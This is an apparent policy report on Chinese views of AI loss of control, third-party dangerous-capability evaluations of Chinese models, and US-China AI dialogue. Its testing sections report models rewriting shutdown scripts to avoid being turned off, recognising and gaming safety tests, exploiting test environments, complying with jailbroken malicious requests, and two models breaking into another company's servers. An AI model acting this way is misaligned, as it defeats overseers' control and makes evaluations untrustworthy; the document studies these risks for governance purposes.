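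In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In a newspaper commentary on the speech, Zhang Xin listed loss of control among the dangers, after biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs.

In July 2026 Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference for the first time, as Concordia AI noted. According to Zhong, Xi asked how people should live with machines that begin to think. Xi made four recommendations. The second was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable, and the others concerned openness, cultural exchange and global governance. In Washington that September, he said that AI must stay under "human control".

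Beijing's reaction to American warnings that month was much cooler. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards a technology that could kill everyone. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argued that someone also needed to make China "properly scared". The warnings did reach Chinese readers, since the state-run Global Times relayed an American report on three Anthropic researchers who feared human extinction (translated on Cowhig's blog, 2026). But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown, the Foreign Ministry called it "fearmongering" and Chinese state media a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke likewise reports that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back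 (*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026).

Chinese leaders accept that AI might escape control but deny that the answer is to build it more slowly, and these positions are consistent. They have good reason to suspect a slowdown proposed by the leading companies, because it would preserve those companies' lead. Trump also rejected restraint, but he argued that it would benefit only China.

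### An institute that ranked the risk "medium-low"

On 24 November 2025, a year before the *Qiushi* essay, the government institute CAICT published a report on AI safety that gave loss of control a fairly low priority. The report graded risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. The table shows the results as AI Safety in China summarised them.

| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's reasons |
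|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harms that current systems already cause | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Less severe, but likely and based on mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon and based on immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the trial stage, or threats of limited scope | Little present danger |

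CAICT's method puts distant catastrophes at a disadvantage. Suppose loss of control were 100 times less likely than a data leak but would do a million times as much harm. Its expected harm (likelihood × severity) would be 10,000 times greater, yet CAICT would still rank it lower. CAICT also partly counts low likelihood twice by treating immature technology as a separate reason for a low ranking. In CAICT's defence, nobody has a reliable figure for the likelihood of losing control, and an agency with limited staff can do more about problems it already knows how to test for. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It published the ranking eight months before the accident at OpenAI, which was evidence that the danger is less remote than CAICT had assumed.

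The ranking did not come from ignorance of foreign research, since the four authors cited German and American work. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that they were affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The authors also listed "value alignment lapses", meaning failures to make a model share human values, among unknown risks. But Ding had also noticed CAICT's own safety tests becoming narrower. In April 2024 they covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity in models. In the first quarter of 2025 CAICT reported only on hallucinations.

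In the same month as CAICT's report, other experts gave the danger far more prominence at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report with about 40 contributors that described risks to "even human survival". They wanted international emergency procedures under which governments could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the use of a model. AI Safety in China thought this might influence the CAC, but found the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

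### Scientists, scholars and developers

Zeng is among the Chinese scientists who treat the danger as urgent. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation between him and one of its commentators (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Others include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and two of his colleagues at Tsinghua: Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy. All three co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned in *Science* of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Outside the universities, an expert at a leading national security think tank also warned in late 2025 that people could lose control of AI, as AI Safety in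 China reported.

Those who put AI development first are in a strong position because the state's plans reward that priority. The Economist reported in 2024 that Yin Hejun, the science minister, had called development China's greatest source of security. It also reported that Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence, had compared AI's importance to that of China's early nuclear and satellite programmes. On this view, falling behind the United States is a more certain danger than losing control of an AI system that does not yet exist.

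Su and Jia (2025) accept that AI is dangerous, but in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy") they object to treating it like nuclear technology. They argue that the two differ in their nature and in how they cause harm, and that a Cold War model of two superpowers leaves out everyone else. They want governance that fits AI better. Their objection matters for any agreement between Washington and Beijing, because it would not bind a company or a criminal group elsewhere.

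Developers have a different worry. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code for AI chips, mainly feared that a few companies would own the best AI, and he trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share it. In September 2026, he predicted that AI would match his work within six months to a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post in which he said he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", since other companies would make him redundant even if he stopped. For someone who fears that a few companies will own the best AI, a slowdown led by American companies would make things worse, and cheap open models are a form of protection.

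Some companies are also working towards the process Qing warned of. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI as capable as people but have thought less about AI that is far more capable. If so, they may see self-improvement as a way to save labour and overlook how it could weaken human control.

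### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have used the International Dialogues on AI Safety to try to agree on the danger of losing control of AI. The participants speak for themselves, not for their governments. They signed a joint statement after each of the first four meetings.

| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Register the most powerful models; spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
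| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on preparing for emergencies; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Make developers show that a system is safe before they deploy it; set red lines that others can verify |

The Beijing statement is the most specific about what AI must not do. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng signed it, as did Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known computer scientists outside China. The Chinese signatories also included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu. In summary, their red lines were:

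1. **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. **Power.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. **Weapons.** No system should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
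5. **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Several of these lines forbid an ability, whether or not a system ever uses it. They are strict, since a developer would have to stop before any harm occurred. They are also hard to apply, because someone has to measure the ability, and a system that could deceive its testers might hide it. Words such as "unduly" would need definitions before regulators could use them. The accident at OpenAI, in which two models broke into another company's servers on their own, suggests that systems are already close to crossing the fourth line, though the scientists' wording requires serious losses. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model raises the question of whether it would cross the first line, which the company's chief executive signed. Zhipu could answer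 that people would approve and supervise the training.

Evidence that the dialogues influenced policy is circumstantial. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul, the only Chinese company among the original signatories. TC260's description of AI that copies itself and seeks power followed in September. In 2025, the World Internet Conference report included emergency procedures like those that Zeng and others had proposed in Venice. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for frontier risks also uses "red lines". But TC260's drafters could have found the same ideas in published research, and many other people were promoting them.

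The signatories' access to officials is better documented. Xue has chaired a national committee of experts on AI governance, Fu is a former Foreign Ministry official, and Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work. They can bring ideas to the people who draft Chinese policy, but they have not yet turned a red line into law. Western signatories have had little more success with their own governments.

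In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University describes scientists and officials from many countries nodding gravely in Shanghai as Hinton spoke about AI threatening human survival. She calls the consensus only apparent and warns against taking agreement at such gatherings at face value.

### Diplomacy, political control or real concern?

Some observers think Chinese statements about loss of control serve other purposes, possibly diplomatic ones. Talk of shared dangers makes China look responsible, appeals to poorer countries and puts American export controls in a bad light. The *Qiushi* essay fits this interpretation fairly well. It is about global governance, blames other countries for the lack of cooperation, and proposes nothing that would be difficult for Chinese companies.

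Another possible purpose is to protect the Party's power. Channing Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, argues that Americans are weighing safety against speed, while China is mainly weighing control against speed. She asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen named six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He feared that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest, and wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and more domestic technology. Thorbecke likewise argues in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart.

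Neither purpose explains all the evidence. The 2024 decision and its study guide mainly addressed the Party's own officials. CAICT's ranking is also hard to explain as diplomacy, because an institute trying to impress foreigners would hardly have called the danger medium-low. The institute appears to have been dividing up real work. Chinese researchers are also publishing more. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The count does not measure quality, and much of the work may concern misuse, but researchers would not need so many papers to support a diplomatic slogan.

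Officials who want political control can also have a real fear of losing control of machines. The Party distrusts any organisation it cannot supervise, and it has the same reason to distrust an AI system that ignores instructions. Chen connected the two subjects in an essay from early 2025, where he repeated the slogan that technology must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* took as a sign of concern about loss of control. Because *anquan* is ambiguous, officials with different fears can use the same words.

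The scientists' concern is therefore probably sincere, and some officials share it. Lee's stronger point is that the people who study extreme risks have much less authority than the security services and the economic planners. She also finds little sign in the army's public doctrine that anyone there favours restraint. Companies can lose their business for breaking the rules on political content but face no comparable penalty for neglecting loss of control.

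Pressure on the companies may be growing. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* on 1 December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. Concordia AI had reported in September that the CAC was flagging loss of control, and in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. A binding duty to test for loss of control would be much stronger evidence of official concern than another essay, because Chinese developers would bear the cost. Given Zhipu's plans, regulators could start by requiring the company to explain which parts of its next model's training people still direct, and how they would stop the training.

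## Tests of Chinese models for dangerous capabilities

China's approval tests mainly check what a chatbot tells the public. Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen, or could escape human control. Chinese law does not require companies to run these tests regularly. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, says regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Most public evidence about dangerous capabilities therefore comes from testers outside the companies.

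### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI has run a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform since late 2025. The first version covered models from 15 developers, Chinese and foreign, and four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each risk, the platform gives a model a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for how reliably it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves safely. It then combines the two into a Risk Index. A simplified index of this kind would be:

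R = C × (1 − S)

Here C is capability on a scale from 0 to 100, and S is the share of cases in which the model behaves safely. A model with C = 80 and S = 0.9 has a risk of 8, while a less capable model with C = 50 and S = 0.4 has a risk of 30.

An index like this can rate the strongest models as the safest. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families scored consistently low on all four risks, while the scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and then fell. Over the year, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by 31 per cent for cyberattack, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control.

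The index is less informative about open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a user who removes the safeguards reduces S to almost zero. The weaker model in the example would then have a risk of 50. The capability score is a more cautious guide for these models.

Concordia AI launched the platform's second version at the Shanghai conference on 19 July 2026. The next month, its *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is a much bigger jump than in the first year, though changes to the tests may account for part of it. Testers choose such thresholds as warning levels, so crossing one does not prove that a model could cause a catastrophe. The right response also depends on why a combined score rose. A developer can strengthen weak safeguards, but if the model has become more capable, better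 safeguards will help only while the developer controls access to it. In May, Concordia AI had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

### DeepSeek commissions a test

In November 2026 Concordia AI published a more detailed study of a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had paid for. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares an August version of V4-Pro with the April version and with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

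The August version was less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all four of the platform's risk areas and in a fifth, harmful manipulation. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought it might help less knowledgeable people with certain laboratory problems.

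In tests for loss of control, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 per cent of relevant cases without added guardrails, and in 12 per cent with them. But the model often recognised this type of test as a test, so neither percentage reliably predicts what it would do in real use. A model that suspects a scenario is fictional may behave unusually well, or may act out the story.

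Attempts to get round the model's safety training lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. DeepSeek applies these guardrails on its own servers but cannot enforce them on a downloaded copy, so the results without guardrails are the ones that matter for an open release.

Concordia AI could only send the model requests and read its replies, as a paying customer could. A tester with only that access cannot examine how a company trained a model, or test one that the company has not released. The study also came too late to influence V4-Pro's release, since DeepSeek had already replaced the model with V4.1-Flash in September.

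Outside evaluators increasingly face models that recognize tests. In June 2026, the research laboratory Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when someone was evaluating them (Constantin 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) warns that testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. Concordia AI also caught DeepSeek's model looking up answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment, which can make a model seem more capable than it is.

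### CAICT and the coding models

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, ranks loss of control low among AI risks, but in July 2025 it assessed 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". AI Safety in China concluded that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

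People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced phrasing, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. Alibaba made nine of the 15 models, so the results reflect its models more than any other developer's.

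CAICT did not name the models behind most of its results, so customers could not use the results to avoid the two high-risk models. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding nevertheless withdrew his earlier judgement that CAICT's safety tests had narrowed to hallucinations, because he had missed its work on coding. CAICT also reported that harmful outputs from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to manipulate it.

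For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The five categories are models, development platforms, applications such as AI smartphones, the use of AI for security work, and infrastructure. The coding tests continue, and a new one rates how autonomously AI writes code. Because participation is voluntary, a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part, so a certificate is more useful as advertising than as a measure of the whole industry.

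### What CAISI measures

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. Its first study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's lagged on performance, cost, security and adoption, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. When CAISI used a common jailbreak to get past the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

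In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. CAISI then converted ability into a rating on which 400 points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800. That gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4-Pro gets right half the time.

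CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models released about two months before it. On a set of difficult cybersecurity challenges, V4-Pro scored an estimated 32 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after K3 became available online and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing its weights. The table gives the main results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

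| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks on which the model achieved the most serious kind of exploit | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

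K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Its single complete attack matters because only four publicly released models, all closed, had managed one in earlier tests. But only one of K3's ten attempts succeeded, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the result does not overturn a late 2025 finding by Chinese researchers, reported by AI Safety in China, that none of seven frontier models could get past real cyber defences.

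Critics can fairly object to how CAISI presents some of its work. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 included a "CCP alignment score", the share of Communist Party talking points that a model repeats. The model scored 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Listing censorship beside cyber ability mixes a political complaint with a danger that both governments recognise, although censorship does matter to buyers. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's first DeepSeek study to argue against relying on foreign AI.

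The Center for a New American Security wants the department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release, which would leave little time for careful testing. The Chinese editors who introduced a translation on Huxiu called the proposal a product of adversarial thinking, meant to justify suppressing China.

The V4-Pro study is harder to dismiss as propaganda. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, explained its method and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a finding in DeepSeek's favor, that V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

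### Promises and red lines

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about risks. CnAISDA, the association that represents China abroad on AI safety, issued an expanded version in July 2025 that added frontier risks and international cooperation. The commitments are voluntary and do not require companies to say how dangerous a model must be before they stop work on it.

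The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, divides testing into seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Each area has two thresholds. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger protections and a controlled release. One that crosses the "red line" should not be released, and its developer may have to suspend development.

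In its first round of tests, the laboratory found that no model crossed a red line. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and none crossed it for cyberattack. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These results are more than a year old and predate Kimi K3.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that draws on the framework's second version, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will approve online services and open weights separately. Before it releases a model's weights, it will test the model without the guardrails that run on its servers. It sorts models into three tiers for each kind of risk, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; its strongest models face stricter review before open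 release").

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Extra analysis against red lines, strict protections and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or beyond the frontier | As for L2, with evidence of an ample safety margin below the red line |

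The August version of V4-Pro would apparently have fallen into L1 in every area, since it trailed the best open models in all of them. The reasoning behind the tiers is that a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is available to everybody. But this makes DeepSeek's standard depend on what its competitors release. If a company with no such policy publishes a more dangerous model first, DeepSeek's next model may qualify for the lightest review.

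The ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and will invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. Its members may therefore have to refuse a release that their own departments want. Liu doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### What developers disclose

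DeepSeek's policy is unusual for a Chinese company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, compares twelve policies, none of them from mainland China. Chinese companies also rarely publish safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and could match published safety results to only 31. Nine of those had results at or before launch.

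The 3.6 per cent figure probably makes frontier developers look worse than they are, because it counts small and specialised models equally with flagships. It also excludes private tests. But results for 31 models in more than five years are very few, and safety results do not necessarily concern dangerous capabilities.

Among the nine companies, DeepSeek now has the most detailed public assessment of dangerous capabilities, though an outside group wrote it. Zhipu had begun to share more about how it assesses risk by late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It also released GLM-5.3 in stages. Moonshot has curbed cyber offence by its models, but the most informative public figures for K3 come from the American and British governments, and those for Alibaba's coding models come from CAICT. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun do not regularly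 publish such results.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish much more than Chinese companies do, including results for cyber and biological risks when they release major models. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that American companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, and criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI and France's Mistral ignored the institute's survey, as did Alibaba and DeepSeek.

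### Could the two countries compare results?

CAISI in the United States and Concordia AI in China have each tested V4-Pro and Kimi K3, and both study cyber misuse. Their scores are not directly comparable, partly because the two organizations treat safeguards differently. CAISI and its British partner tested closed American models with outer safeguards turned off, to measure the most the models could do. Concordia AI cannot turn off those safeguards, so a model may refuse a task that it would perform in CAISI's tests. Concordia AI checks its logs for such refusals.

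The scales are also separate. CAISI's ratings, like Arena's, have no natural zero, so a rating of 800 means nothing by itself. Two institutes could link their scales by running the same open model, such as Kimi K3, on their own tasks with the same tools and the same limit on computation. Neither would have to reveal its private questions, which lose their value if they leak into training data.

Differences in coverage are harder to reconcile. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models focus on general ability, cybersecurity and censorship. They give no scores for biological weapons or loss of control, two of the areas where Concordia AI has the most to offer. CAICT would have to name the models it tested before a foreign tester could check its results.

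Some information already passes between the two countries unofficially. In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters (Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area*). The two governments could most easily exchange test results for open models, which either can check for itself. Results for closed models would be more valuable to the other side, but they could also reveal what a rival's best system can do and where its safeguards fail.

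## The US-China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to them in San Francisco the previous November, as Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) recounts. The two governments planned a second round but never held it, and they didn't formally discuss AI risks again for more than two years.

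### Why the Geneva talks stalled

Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts. China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings calls this a mismatch and says the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

The makeup of each delegation reflected what its government wanted. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans came for a detailed conversation about the most extreme dangers, while the Chinese hoped to get export controls lifted. An engineer who tests models cannot offer to relax a chip rule, and a diplomat cannot explain how a laboratory tests whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so neither delegation could give the other much of what it wanted. Afterwards, Washington complained publicly about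 Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing complained publicly about American restrictions.

Chinese engineers in the room could have made the technical discussion more useful, but they would not have settled the dispute over US chip controls. Beijing presumably chose diplomats because it wanted to talk about chips, and Washington would not ease the controls in return for promises on safety.

The two governments reached one understanding in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the Geneva talks with producing it. Brookings gives the talks less credit. It argues that each government already had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and that they negotiated only when and where to say so.

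### What changed by 2026

Brookings dates the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but let selected organisations use it to repair their systems. This programme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of them was Chinese, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

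This gave both governments a reason to talk. Singer points out that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that AI could help criminals attack American banks on a large scale. China faced the same danger but had no access to the American model best able to find weaknesses in Chinese software.

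Chinese experts also had more to contribute than in 2024. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks resembled his company's. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos in an essay published on the first day of Trump's visit to Beijing. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

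### Beijing, 13 to 15 May

Before the summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were considering three subjects. Scholars at Fudan University summarised these as failures of frontier models or loss of control over them, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open models. Neither government had published an agenda.

Both governments confirmed afterwards that they would hold talks. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or list of subjects. Bessent described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements.

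Bessent also expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, a timeline Beijing did not confirm. They took about 18 weeks to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. On AI, vagueness meant that both governments could announce progress without first settling whether the talks would cover terrorists, weapons or the behaviour of AI models.

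### New York, 20 September

The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. Xinhua's report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and named no technical experts. Four days later, the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the session the "first dialogue" on AI held under the trade consultations, which excludes the Geneva talks.

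Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Chinese accounts did not mention the proposal at the time, but Beijing accepted a version of it within a week.

Brookings had relayed a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and feared that he would make the talks too political. China sent its chief trade negotiator instead, so officials with similar roles led both delegations. This removed one cause of the mismatch in Geneva, but public accounts do not indicate that either government brought the people who test models.

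### Washington, 24 and 25 September

Trump and Xi described their aims for AI differently on the day they met. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI, "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said AI must always remain under human control. Xi also told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

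The two governments' written results were closer together. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China published its list the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares their passages on AI.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese text of 26 September |
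|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

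The texts differ only in the name and minor wording, so officials probably negotiated the passage together. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's published text does not support this. The English version uses "AI", and the Chinese version uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence.

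The American name is also misleading. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for AI in general. Someone who knew only the American name could conclude that the talks were about machines that do not exist yet. The difference has little practical effect while officials are only exchanging views. It would matter more in a written agreement, where the two sides would have to say which systems they meant.

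Neither text commits either country to test a model, limit its abilities or delay its release. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy alone would.

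Beijing then called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China wants the United Nations to have a larger role in governing AI, so it may come to see the dialogue as a first step towards the global governance that the White House has ruled out.

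### Bessent's agenda and the Treasury's role

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the American agenda on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried Reuters' report of the speech. Bessent listed four aims for the dialogue:

- **Shared risks.** The two governments would guard against dangers that both face and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".
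- **Testing.** They would exchange good practice in evaluating advanced models before release.
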